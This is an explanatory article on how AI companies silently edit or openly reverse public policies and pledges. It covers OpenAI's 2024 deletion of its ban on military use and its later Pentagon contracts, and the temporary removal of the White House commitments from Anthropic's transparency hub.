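# Silent policy edits and announced reversals by AI companies

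## What separates a silent edit from an announced reversal?

AI companies publish rules for using their models, statements of principle, plans for handling dangerous capabilities and lists of promises made to governments. No law required most of these documents, and the companies can revise them when they like. Several have dropped or softened promises in such revisions. How much the public learns about these changes varies widely. In January 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its rules for customers without announcing it. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported the removal two days later. In February 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gave up a pledge to pause development if, in Semafor's summary, its models' capability far outstripped safety research. Anthropic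 published a long explanation the same day.

OpenAI's deletion is a silent edit, which is a substantive change to a public document that the company does not mention in any notice, announcement or changelog (the company's own list of what differs between two versions of a document). Anthropic's change is close to an announced reversal, in which a company says publicly what it had pledged, that the pledge is gone or weaker, and why. Many cases fall between the two. In a partly announced change, a company announces a revision but leaves out one or more weakenings, which are changes that narrow a commitment, make it optional or remove it.

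### The documents

A usage policy governs what customers may do with a company's models, and it restricts customers far more than it restricts the company. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) requires every user to follow the rules, states that violators may lose access, and allows the company to grant chosen partners exceptions case by case. When a company deletes a prohibition, customers gain a permission, and observers also take the deletion as a sign of which customers the company wants.

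Principles pages cover the company's own conduct. Google first published its AI Principles in 2018, and its 2025 blog post *Responsible AI* distinguishes them from its terms of use, which contain the prohibitions that apply to customers. Nobody signs a principles page, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) cites earlier work on AI ethics for the point that ethics principles bind no one until something turns them into enforceable practice.

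A safety framework is a company's published policy on testing for severe risks and on the safeguards it will then apply. Twelve developers have published one, including Anthropic (the Responsible Scaling Policy), OpenAI (the Preparedness Framework) and Google DeepMind (the Frontier Safety Framework). These policies are partly meant for the company's own staff. In the post that introduced version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had wanted "an internal forcing function" to make staff treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model. The post still describes the policy as voluntary, but frameworks now have some legal force. California requires large developers to publish one, and the European Union's code of practice requires the same of companies that sign it. Both also impose duties when a framework is revised.

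A commitment list is a web page where a company lists the voluntary pledges it has signed, often with a government. In July 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House that they would conduct safety research, pay outsiders who found flaws in their systems, and test their own models for weaknesses by attacking them before release. Although these commitments were voluntary, President Biden called them "real" and "concrete", according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*.

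Mission statements are the vaguest of these texts. OpenAI reports its mission to the US tax authority on Form 990, the annual return of tax-exempt organisations. The management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim noticed that the mission on the form released in November 2025 no longer included the word "safely". Fortune (2026) quotes the new mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Both versions are too general to commit OpenAI to any particular act, so an outsider would struggle to show that it had kept or broken either.

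What counts as telling people about a change also depends on who reads the document. A platform can email the users whose data its privacy policy covers, and OpenAI lets people sign up for news about its usage policies. A safety framework has no account holders to email, so its readers depend on the company to post an announcement or keep a changelog.

### Grades of disclosure

An acknowledgement is an explicit statement by the company that an earlier pledge existed and has changed. One that also gives reasons is the fullest disclosure a company can make. Even a short acknowledgement can be informative. In November 2022, OpenAI wrote two sentences in its changelog saying that it no longer required developers to register their applications and would instead use automated and manual monitoring to find violations. The entry identified the old rule and its replacement but gave no reason for the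 change. Anthropic gave several reasons in its February 2026 post, citing the immature science of model evaluation, an "anti-regulatory political climate", and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone.

An itemised changelog lists a company's changes one at a time, with or without reasons. Anthropic (2026) keeps a page of dated entries for its Responsible Scaling Policy and has promised to log all further changes both there and in the policy itself. For several versions it also posts a redline, a copy with the insertions and deletions marked. In May 2025 it used a couple of sentences on the changelog page to disclose a weakening of its ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections for its more capable models. Anthropic wrote that it had amended a footnote to exclude both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the standard, which had previously explicitly excluded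 only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called this a minor revision, but readers can compare the old and new scope and dispute that description.

Other itemised lists don't show whether a rule became stricter or looser. On 21 October 2026 OpenAI listed changes to its usage policies that would take effect thirty days later, linked to the previous version, and repeated the list on a help page (OpenAI, *We’re updating our Usage Policies*, 2026). This was good notice by industry standards, but OpenAI wrote, for example, that it had "clarified" protections for teenagers and requirements for high-stakes uses, and a reader cannot tell from that verb whether either became stricter. Zhu's coding scheme calls such changes "partially announced", meaning that the company names the commitment or its general class but not the direction or substance of the change.

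A company discloses less when it posts only a general notice. OpenAI deleted its ban on military use on 10 January 2024, and its changelog entry for that day records an update "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance". OpenAI told readers that it had revised the page, but not that it had removed the ban. It therefore makes more sense to call a single change silent than a whole revision. One rewrite can contain dozens of changes, and the company may list some, allude to others and omit the rest.

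A company can also announce a new policy in detail without mentioning that it weakens the old one. Google's 2025 post presents new AI Principles under three headings and discusses geopolitical competition and the spread of the technology, but it does not mention that Google had dropped its 2018 promise not to design or deploy AI for weapons or surveillance. Someone who had never seen the old page would have had no reason to look for the promise. Meta, the owner of Facebook, did something similar with its content rules in January 2025. Within hours of its chief executive's public statement about forthcoming policy changes, Open Terms Archive, a project that records successive versions of online services' terms, had detected a rollback of hate-speech protections that was not the statement's focus, according to the project's *Impact Statistics*.

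A prominent post that omits a policy change is not clearly worse for the public than a bland changelog line. The post draws readers' attention to other things, but it also prompts journalists to compare the old and new versions.

At the lowest level of disclosure, the company gives no account of the change. Zhu traced four successive revisions of the safety framework of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and found no changelog, redline or announcement for any of them. Readers had to compare the versions themselves to find out what had changed. Other companies are less consistent. OpenAI's single changelog contains a plain acknowledgement, a remark about clarity and an itemised list, so a company's past candour is a weak guide to how it will handle its next revision.

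### Timing, channel and consent

Those grades describe the content of what a company says. A company also chooses when to say it, by what route, and whether to give people any choice in the matter. Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026) offers a classification along these lines. The researchers collected fourteen policy changes at YouTube, Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok, nearly all from the last five months of 2025 and all as they applied in the United States. They sorted each change on three axes:

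- **Timing:** thirty days' notice or more, less than thirty days, or none in advance.
- **Channel:** a public announcement, a message inside the app, an email, the text of the policy alone, or no notification of any kind.
- **Consent:** whether users had an opportunity to act, for instance by opting out.

Meta gave users early and direct notice of Facebook's December 2025 privacy change, which let it use people's conversations with its AI tools to personalise content and advertising. It told them seventy days ahead by press release, email and in-app message, but offered no way to opt out. In October 2025, YouTube removed colloidal silver, a purported remedy, from the list of harmful substances in its community guidelines. It gave no advance notice, and only the new text showed the change. LinkedIn emailed its users thirty-six days before it widened data sharing with its owner, Microsoft,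 and let them opt out, though it switched the sharing on by default.

The starkest entry also concerns LinkedIn. The researchers found that the company had changed its use of American members' data for training AI without announcing it even in the policy document, and they list the effective date as "unclear". 404 Media's *LinkedIn Is Training AI on User Data Before Updating Its Terms* reports that in September 2024 users found a setting showing that the company was already using their data to improve its generative AI. LinkedIn told 404 Media that it would update its terms "shortly". *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* (Naidu, 2026) points out that when LinkedIn extended the practice to the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada and other places in 2025, it was already in effect everywhere else. European members got an opt-out and a fuller explanation,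 which *LinkedIn shares data with Microsoft and its subsidiaries to train AI models* (Sifaoui, Naidu and Schneider, 2025) attributes to European data protection law.

Six of the fourteen changes reached users only through the policy text, and four of those six also came without advance notice. The researchers count the policy text as a way of notifying users, though a poor one. Under the definition above, however, a change that users can discover only by rereading the policy is a silent edit unless the company also records it in a changelog. The researchers chose the examples to show variety, so the counts do not show how common each practice is. They also appear to have misclassified at least one change. They list YouTube's use of machine learning to estimate users' ages as having at least thirty days' notice, but the dates they give are fifteen days apart.

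The three axes also leave out the content of the message. A company could email every customer a month ahead, offer an opt-out, and still describe the removal of a safeguard as a clarification.

### Text, notice and practice

News coverage tends to use "quietly" for both silent edits and announced reversals. SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) quotes at some length from the blog post in which Google publicised its new principles. TRT World published *Google quietly drops its promise to keep AI out of warfare* (2025) the next day. Google had announced the revision, so "quietly" is accurate only for the removal of the promise. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause. WBUR's *Left to self-police,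 AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) said that the leading companies had "quietly backed away" from safety protocols, although Anthropic had explained its change in a public post. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the same findings on the same day without using the word "quietly".

The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has a narrower concern. It warned companies against loosening their data practices and telling consumers only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to the terms, as Consumer Finance Monitor (2024) reported. Readers who see "quietly" in a headline therefore still need to check what the company published.

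A policy change raises three separate questions: whether the commitment weakened, whether the company said so, and whether its conduct changed. Comparing two dated copies of a page can show that the wording changed, though people may still disagree about whether the new wording is weaker. Showing that a company kept silent requires searching everything it published, and emails and in-app messages are hard to check because they leave little public trace. The Open Terms Archive researchers pieced these messages together from news reports and discussion forums, and they suggest keeping test accounts on each platform to catch future ones. Evidence of conduct has to come from other sources, namely contracts, the product's behaviour and statements to reporters.

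A company's written policy and its practice don't always change together. LinkedIn changed its practice before its written policy. OpenAI did roughly the opposite in October 2025, when it reworded its rules on legal and medical advice. Some lawyers celebrated what they took to be a ban on legal advice, but ChatGPT kept drafting contracts for people who asked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025). A company can also fall short of its commitments without editing them. Transformer judged adherence to the White House pledges "patchy" a year after the companies had made them.

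When OpenAI removed its ban on military use, it was hard to tell even at the time whether the company's conduct had changed. The Intercept could show that the wording was gone, but it called the real-world consequences unclear. In 2023, while the ban was still in the policy, OpenAI had been unwilling to tell The Intercept's reporters whether it would enforce the ban.

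## How did OpenAI's ban on military use disappear?

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm", with examples including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". That day, OpenAI replaced the page. In the new version, it told customers not to "use our service to harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, but no longer mentioned the military. The Decoder's *OpenAI no longer explicitly excludes the use of its AI systems* includes screenshots of both versions.

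On a plain reading, the old list banned any request from an army, whatever its purpose. After the edit, the rule banned uses that would hurt someone, so an army could get help with procurement paperwork but still not with designing a missile. The ban on weapons became slightly broader, since the old wording mentioned only development and the new wording added use.

In a statement quoted by Army Technology, a defence trade site, OpenAI described the new policies as "more readable". The edit was indeed part of a major rewrite, in which The Intercept found many other substantial changes. But neither the statement nor the changelog entry, which mentioned clarity and service-specific guidance, said that OpenAI had removed the ban.

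### What OpenAI told reporters

The Intercept asked OpenAI about the missing words and published its report on 12 January. Niko Felix, a spokesperson, at first explained the edit as a matter of drafting, writing that OpenAI had wanted "universal principles that are both easy to remember and apply" because everyday users could now build their own versions of ChatGPT. Felix described "Don't harm others" as broad but easy to grasp. Felix would not say whether the rule against harm covered all military use, but said that any use of the technology, "including by the military", to develop or use weapons, injure people, destroy property or break into computer systems was not allowed. Felix was already treating the military as a possible customer, but did not say that a ban had been removed.

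In a later email, Felix gave a different reason. OpenAI wanted to pursue certain "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity tools built with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the update was meant "to provide clarity and the ability to have these discussions". The Intercept appears to have received this only after publishing its story, since a note dated 16 January mentions a statement on military use that arrived late. By 14 January, Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* included a fuller version, in which a spokesperson said that OpenAI was "already working with DARPA" and that it was "not clear" whether the old policy's word "military" would have allowed such work.

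In its later statement, OpenAI acknowledged points that Felix's first email had left out. It had particular customers in mind when it removed the word "military". It had also started working with DARPA, a Pentagon agency, while the ban was still in its policy, since DARPA had announced the project, the AI Cyber Challenge, in 2023. OpenAI accepted that the ban might have prohibited that work. It still said its aim was clarity, but it now meant clarity about which defence projects it could take on, whereas Felix had originally meant a text that was easy to read.

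Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said more in an interview at Davos on 16 January. Makanju said many people thought the policy ruled out uses they considered worthwhile "because we previously had what was essentially a blanket prohibition on military". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024) also reported early talks with the US government about preventing suicide among veterans. Makanju identified the old rule, accepted that it had changed and gave a reason, which makes the remark a full acknowledgement. It came six days after the edit and four days after The Intercept's report, and OpenAI did not add it to the policy page. It is also hard to reconcile with the statement to Engadget, because a rule that was essentially a blanket prohibition would have left little doubt about whether it covered a Pentagon project.

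### Was the old wording unclear?

OpenAI's claim of ambiguity has some support in the text. The old policy listed "military and warfare" as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm. In that context, the ban could be read as covering only military work that could injure people, which would not obviously include software that repairs security flaws in open-source code. But the phrase by itself covered anything a military might do, and a lawyer at OpenAI could reasonably have worried about that reading. The DARPA project was also fairly uncontroversial. Its aim was to build software that would automatically fix vulnerabilities and defend infrastructure from cyberattacks, and Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were helping too.

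The ban's ambiguity was a better reason to rewrite it than to delete it. OpenAI could have kept the ban and added a sentence permitting defensive cybersecurity. By October 2025 it had written a more targeted rule that required its approval for national security uses. The ambiguity also doesn't explain the changelog entry. If OpenAI wanted customers to know which defence work it would now allow, it had good reason to say so there.

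The Intercept asked several specialists to compare the two versions. One was Heidy Khlaaf, then engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, who had co-written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers that flagged the risks of military use. Khlaaf argued that OpenAI had moved from a clear prohibition to a policy that "emphasizes flexibility and compliance with the law". Since developing weapons and waging war are often lawful, a policy based on legality permits much that the old one prohibited. Khlaaf also warned that language models make factual errors and are biased, so military operations that rely on them could kill more civilians.

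Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, focused on the change from "military and warfare" to "weapons". The new wording would let OpenAI support what Suchman called "operational infrastructures", as long as nobody used the models to develop a weapon in the narrow sense. Suchman thought that distinction was disingenuous, because a weapon is part of a larger system that includes command and control. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the new language vague and questioned how OpenAI would enforce it. Myers West also pointed to the timing, because AI systems were already being used for targeting in Gaza.

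American defence officials were interested as well. In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, had called AI a key part of the department's plans for innovation, but cautioned that most available products were not yet mature enough to meet its ethical principles. Another Pentagon official had told a conference, apparently with approval, that large language models could help "disrupt critical functions across the department".

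Khlaaf's point about legality goes a little too far as a description of the January 2024 text, because the rule against harming others had no exception for lawful harm, and Felix had confirmed that it applied to the military. The point was more accurate as a forecast, since two years later OpenAI signed an agreement that let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes". Suchman's prediction was also accurate, as the defence work that followed was mostly analysis, logistics and decision support.

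The old ban had not fully kept the military from using OpenAI's models. WIRED reported in 2026, as summarised by Gizmodo, that the Pentagon had experimented with the models in 2023 through Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Microsoft confirmed that its version of the service became available to the US government that year, under Microsoft's own terms. The Intercept had also found custom ChatGPT bots which suggested that military staff were using the product for paperwork. The edit therefore mainly affected OpenAI's own sales, because the company could hardly bid for Pentagon contracts while its public rules banned military use.

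### Partnerships and contracts, 2024 and 2025

On 24 October 2024 the White House published a memorandum on AI and national security, and OpenAI (2024) responded the same day with a post on its own approach. The post lists work with DARPA, the US Agency for International Development and Los Alamos National Laboratory. It says that OpenAI's product policy and national security teams checked each proposed use against the company's policies and values. The future uses it suggests are mild, such as logistics, translation and the study of civilian harm. OpenAI wrote that its policies prohibited using its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons, but did not mention that they had once prohibited all military use. Fortune (2024), which had reported a week earlier that OpenAI seemed to be "veering into the world of defense", did mention the deletion.

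In December 2024 the weapons maker Anduril announced that it would use OpenAI's models to help operators "assess drone threats more quickly and accurately", according to Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?* (2024). This work was plainly military, and it was a hard case for the new rule because a system that helps soldiers shoot down drones protects people but also destroys property and is arguably part of a weapon.

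In April 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience at Vanderbilt University that the company really wanted to work on national security and was "proud to" do so, OODA Loop reported. Two months later the Defense Department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. The department's notice, quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI wins US$200mil contract with US military* (2025), described prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". Eighteen months earlier, OpenAI's rules had listed "military and warfare" as a prohibited use. OpenAI presented the contract as the start of a new programme, OpenAI for Government, and does not appear to have mentioned the old ban in connection with this contract or the Anduril partnership.

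Much more about the contract came out in September 2026, after The Intercept sued for the records and obtained over 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had signed similar deals to build tools that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The companies also agreed to run "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they would tell the Pentagon what dangers they expected from their own future models. In comments reproduced by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf, by then its chief scientist, said she considered it dubious and dangerous to assume that AI companies are good at such forecasting.

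### The agreements of 2026

On 9 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform with three million civilian and military users. The Pentagon wanted the right to "all lawful uses", so OpenAI could not add its own restrictions on how the department used the product. Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reported that the company had deliberated for months over whether employees would accept this. It agreed, but supplied the same ChatGPT that civilians use, which could still refuse some requests. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) calls the deployment "the next phase of our national security work" and traces that work back to DARPA and the 2025 pilot, without mentioning the years when it banned military use. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that the product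 was approved for unclassified work on 31 August, after months of security testing.

OpenAI reached a larger agreement with the Pentagon within three weeks. Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon had collapsed over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and late on 27 February Altman announced that OpenAI would deploy its models on the Pentagon's classified network. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions.

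The contract language that OpenAI quoted is looser than those headings. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes". The contract bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own only when "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI argued that other safeguards would close the gaps this leaves. It would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety filters and involve staff with security clearances. It also said the contract fixed the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen the limits.

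The post does not mention the old ban. In it, OpenAI says it had not taken classified work earlier because "we did not feel that our safeguards and systems were ready". That may be true of classified work in particular, but until January 2024 OpenAI's published rules were also an obstacle. OpenAI also criticises rival companies in the post for relying mainly on usage policies to prevent misuse by national security customers. By 2026, then, it regarded usage policies, where its own ban had appeared, as a poor safeguard.

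Critics found a gap in the surveillance terms almost immediately. The contract barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but US agencies can lawfully buy personal data from brokers. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that analysing such data with AI could amount to mass surveillance. On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment that prohibits the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired data. OpenAI put a dated notice at the top of its post and quoted the added text in full, neither of which it had done in January 2024.

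OpenAI had still released only selected passages of the contract. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026), a former Pentagon official called the word "intentional" a "get out of jail free card", and Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, said only publishing the contract could settle the matter. OpenAI said the department had "affirmed" that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not use its services, but neither of the clauses it quoted contains that promise. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, had offered a fuller explanation of the terms and then told a critic she was not obliged to share contract language.

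When OpenAI announced the amendment, it also had an active $3.5 million contract with the Pentagon's cyberwarfare branch, according to Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*. Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency, so the contract does not contradict the assurance about the NSA.

A dispute from September 2026 shows how little outsiders can verify. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's contract, obtained by The Intercept, in which the Pentagon sought models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning models that would seldom decline a request. A separate document indicated that both parties had agreed on 6 February to an expanded version with the same number. OpenAI told Biddle that the clause came from an early draft, that it had rejected the language and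 that the signed contract does not contain it. Yet The Intercept had requested only final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Both accounts agree that the Pentagon asked for such a clause, but whether OpenAI ever accepted it remains unsettled.

### OpenAI's current rules

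OpenAI came closest to a written acknowledgement in July 2026, when it published its principles for national security partnerships. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says that the company held listening sessions with staff and brought in an outside expert, David Kris, to help with the process. The principles "do not categorically exclude" the use of its technology in "offensive and defensive military operations". Work on targeting is also "not categorically disallowed", though systems that automate much of it need closer scrutiny. OpenAI rules out mass domestic surveillance, help in evading legal oversight, and decisions on the use of force without "appropriate human judgment", though that judgement need not extend to every action the system takes.

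This is close to the opposite of a ban on "military and warfare". OpenAI wrote that the principles "reflect an evolution in our approach", which it attributed to changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and global threats. It did not describe the earlier approach. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, was blunter. "Boy oh boy has that changed," he told Axios that month, referring to AI companies' earlier broad prohibitions on military work.

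The usage policy has changed too, and in some respects it is now stricter than the text of January 2024.

| Version | Weapons | Military and national security work |
|---|---|---|
| Before 10 January 2024 | Bans "weapons development" | Bans "military and warfare" |
| From 10 January 2024 | Bans using the service to "develop or use weapons" | No explicit mention of the military |
| From 29 October 2025 | Bans "weapons development, procurement, or use" | National security and intelligence uses need OpenAI's approval |
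| From 20 November 2026 | Same wording as in 2025 | Approval rule extended to law enforcement; OpenAI may grant chosen partners exceptions to some bans |

The 2025 wording made national security a restricted category again, according to the copy on Practice Source, a site for lawyers. Users without OpenAI's approval now face a clearer barrier than in 2024. The change mattered much less for the Pentagon, which already had that approval.

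The text reproduced by Practice Source has no clause on exceptions, so for most of 2026 OpenAI's public page banned weapons procurement and use while its contract allowed Pentagon use for all lawful purposes. The November 2026 revision narrows that mismatch by stating that OpenAI may exempt specific partners from "certain restrictions", without specifying which ones. OpenAI announced the revision as incorporating "existing national security principles" and their approval requirements, and neither the changelog nor OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) mentions the new power to make exceptions. OpenAI could fairly reply that its contracts already contained such permissions and that the page now describes them. Under the revision, a customer's private agreement can override the public rules, so comparing two versions of the policy page will not reveal what the Pentagon may do.

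OpenAI has added three entries to the changelog since the ban disappeared, but none mentions the ban. The company also has not amended the entry for 10 January 2024.

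## What happened to pledges deleted from Anthropic's and OpenAI's public pages?

OpenAI never restored its ban on military use, but Anthropic restored an entry that went missing from its website's list of commitments in early 2025. The entry recorded what the company had promised the White House in 2023. A watchdog group noticed the gap, an Anthropic co-founder replied that the company still followed the commitments, and the entry was back by late August. Anthropic may therefore have removed only the listing and kept the pledge. OpenAI has also dropped wording from its mission statement and withdrawn an offer to show the public its governing documents. In both cases, it also matters whether OpenAI dropped the commitment or only the text.

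### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, summarise the eight commitments, under which companies would:

1. test models by attacking them, using both staff and outsiders, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking;
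2. share information about risks with governments and with each other;
3. protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, including by insiders;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how safe they are;
7. research risks to society, including bias, discrimination and loss of privacy;
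8. apply AI to major social problems and help people learn about it.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) describes the commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". In the September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies say they intend to keep the commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. It makes no exception for a change of president. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues point out that this did not undo the commitments. Anthropic's pledge was therefore still in force, by its own terms, when it disappeared from the company's list.

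### The missing entry on Anthropic's hub

Anthropic had deliberately published its promises in one place. MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* reports that the original page detailed 72 promises made over sixteen months. The earliest archived copy is dated November 2024, sixteen months after the White House commitments of July 2023, so the count probably began with them.

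By March 2025 the page had a new name, the Transparency Hub. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' policies, said in posts on X that the 2023 commitments were no longer on it. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) covered the posts on 6 March. The missing commitments included promises to share information about risks and to research bias and discrimination. The page still included separate commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which companies had also made to the Biden White House.

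Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to the thread, "This isn't a change in substance and has caused some confusion," and added that the company was working on a fix. Clark also said, "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments." People of Color in Tech paraphrased this as saying that the removal was not intentional, but Clark doesn't say that in the passages it quotes. Clark denied that the policy had changed but did not explain how the entry disappeared. Someone could easily have dropped it by accident while reorganising the page, which had just been renamed, but Clark's reply would also be true if someone had removed it on purpose, thinking that a pledge to the previous administration no longer needed advertising.

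The political background is also inconclusive. Trump had recently ordered federal agencies to promote AI "free from ideological bias", which gave companies a reason to play down work on discrimination. But a company trying to erase its association with Biden would presumably have removed the commitments on sexual imagery too.

Anthropic's archived copy of the hub dated 28 August 2025 lists "White House's Voluntary Commitments for Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI" as the fourth of eight items. Anthropic had therefore restored the entry within six months of the complaint, and possibly within days. The copy has no note about the removal or restoration.

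An older copy of the page is stamped "Last updated Nov 19, 2024", but that date is unreliable. It too lists the White House commitments as item 04, but it also describes the Anthropic Economic Index, a research project on AI and jobs, as already launched. The index launched in February 2025, so Anthropic must have edited the page after the stamped date. The copy could show the page shortly before the entry disappeared or shortly after it came back.

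Deleting one entry was enough to take the 2023 White House commitments off the hub, because they appeared only in the list at the bottom of the page. Most sections describe something Anthropic does and end with a "Related Commitments" line listing the pledges that the practice serves. In both archived copies, these lines include the G7 code of conduct, the commitments made at the 2024 Seoul summit and several others, but not the White House commitments.

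The "Related Commitments" lines on the version that Anthropic updated on 23 July 2026 omit the 2023 pledge, although they now include newer ones such as the Trusted Tech Alliance. This is only weak evidence about whether the pledge is still on the list, because the lines also omitted it in August 2025, when it was on the list.

The hub now offers archived copies for each half-year since January 2025, so readers can compare versions without relying on an outside archive. But the copies don't show edits that were made and reversed between saves. If a company deletes an entry in March and restores it in April, the January and June copies will both include it. Neither of the two older copies shows the gap that The Midas Project reported.

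Small edits to this page can matter because Anthropic relies on it elsewhere. In April 2025, about six weeks after the entry went missing, the company filed its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) on risk management. In answer to a question about how Anthropic classifies different types of risk, the report refers readers to the "Risk Identification" section of the hub. If Anthropic rewrites that section, it also changes the report's answer without changing the report's date.

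### Changes of substance on the same page

The copies also show a change that affected users far more than the missing entry did. In the copy stamped November 2024, Anthropic wrote that by default it did not train its models on data from any users or customers, including people with free accounts. By July 2026, the equivalent passage on Anthropic's hub read "customers can choose to opt-out of model training through their account settings". Anthropic had announced to consumers in August 2025 that their default was changing, so this was not a silent edit, but someone who read only the current hub would not learn of the earlier pledge.

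Anthropic also made a smaller change to its wording on security. The older copy has the heading "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards" and says that Anthropic considers the methods of "significant threat actors, including nation-states". The 2026 version shortens the heading to "Cybersecurity Safeguards" and refers instead to "sophisticated threat actors". This may be ordinary tidying, since a sophisticated attacker can be a state. But protection against insiders was part of the third White House commitment, and Anthropic had already narrowed that protection in its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, a change it recorded in a changelog. The hub has only a "last updated" date, so readers can't tell from it whether the new wording reflects a new practice.

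### Did the companies keep the commitments?

The hub cannot prove Clark's claim that nothing of substance had changed, because that claim was about Anthropic's conduct. Wang and colleagues provide the most systematic outside check. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text, and applied them to all sixteen signatories. A company scored a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports, and stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024. Two of them independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

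OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. The average was 53.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September.

Whether a company displays a pledge is evidently a poor guide to whether it keeps it. All sixteen companies had publicly accepted the same commitments, but many published little evidence of meeting them. Eleven published no evidence of meeting any part of the commitment to protect model weights. The study's abstract gives the average score for that commitment as about 17%, while the results section gives 22.9%, which doesn't fit the company scores. Anthropic had the second-highest score in the study, yet the pledge disappeared from its list a few months later.

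However, the scores don't prove that Clark was right. All the evidence predates the deletion, so the study could not have detected a change of conduct in 2025. Some points were also easy to earn. Anthropic received full marks for watermarking sound and images, but many companies met those indicators only because their models produce neither, and Anthropic described Claude's output as text only. The study is least informative about the promise that made the headline. The seventh commitment mentions bias and discrimination in its title, but its four indicators cover trust and safety teams, safety research, privacy and children, so a company could have stopped all its research on bias without losing a point.

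On bias, Anthropic says in both archived copies of the hub and in the 2026 version that it studies "representation and discrimination" as a risk and conducts research on discriminatory outputs. These are the company's own descriptions and include no measure of effort, but they are more consistent with Clark's account than with a quiet withdrawal.

Wang and colleagues could give credit only for what companies had published, and they complain that companies often retire documents or bury them several layers deep. A company that takes down its evidence will therefore look less compliant to the next researchers who check, even if its conduct hasn't changed. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to report publicly on what they have done, for example after six months. The White House had set up no system for monitoring the 2023 commitments, so monitoring depended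 on voluntary disclosures such as Anthropic's hub.

Anthropic has since argued that voluntary disclosure needs legal backing. It said SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, would ensure that such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". The law covers those frameworks, not a list of pledges made to a former president.

### The word "safely" in OpenAI's mission

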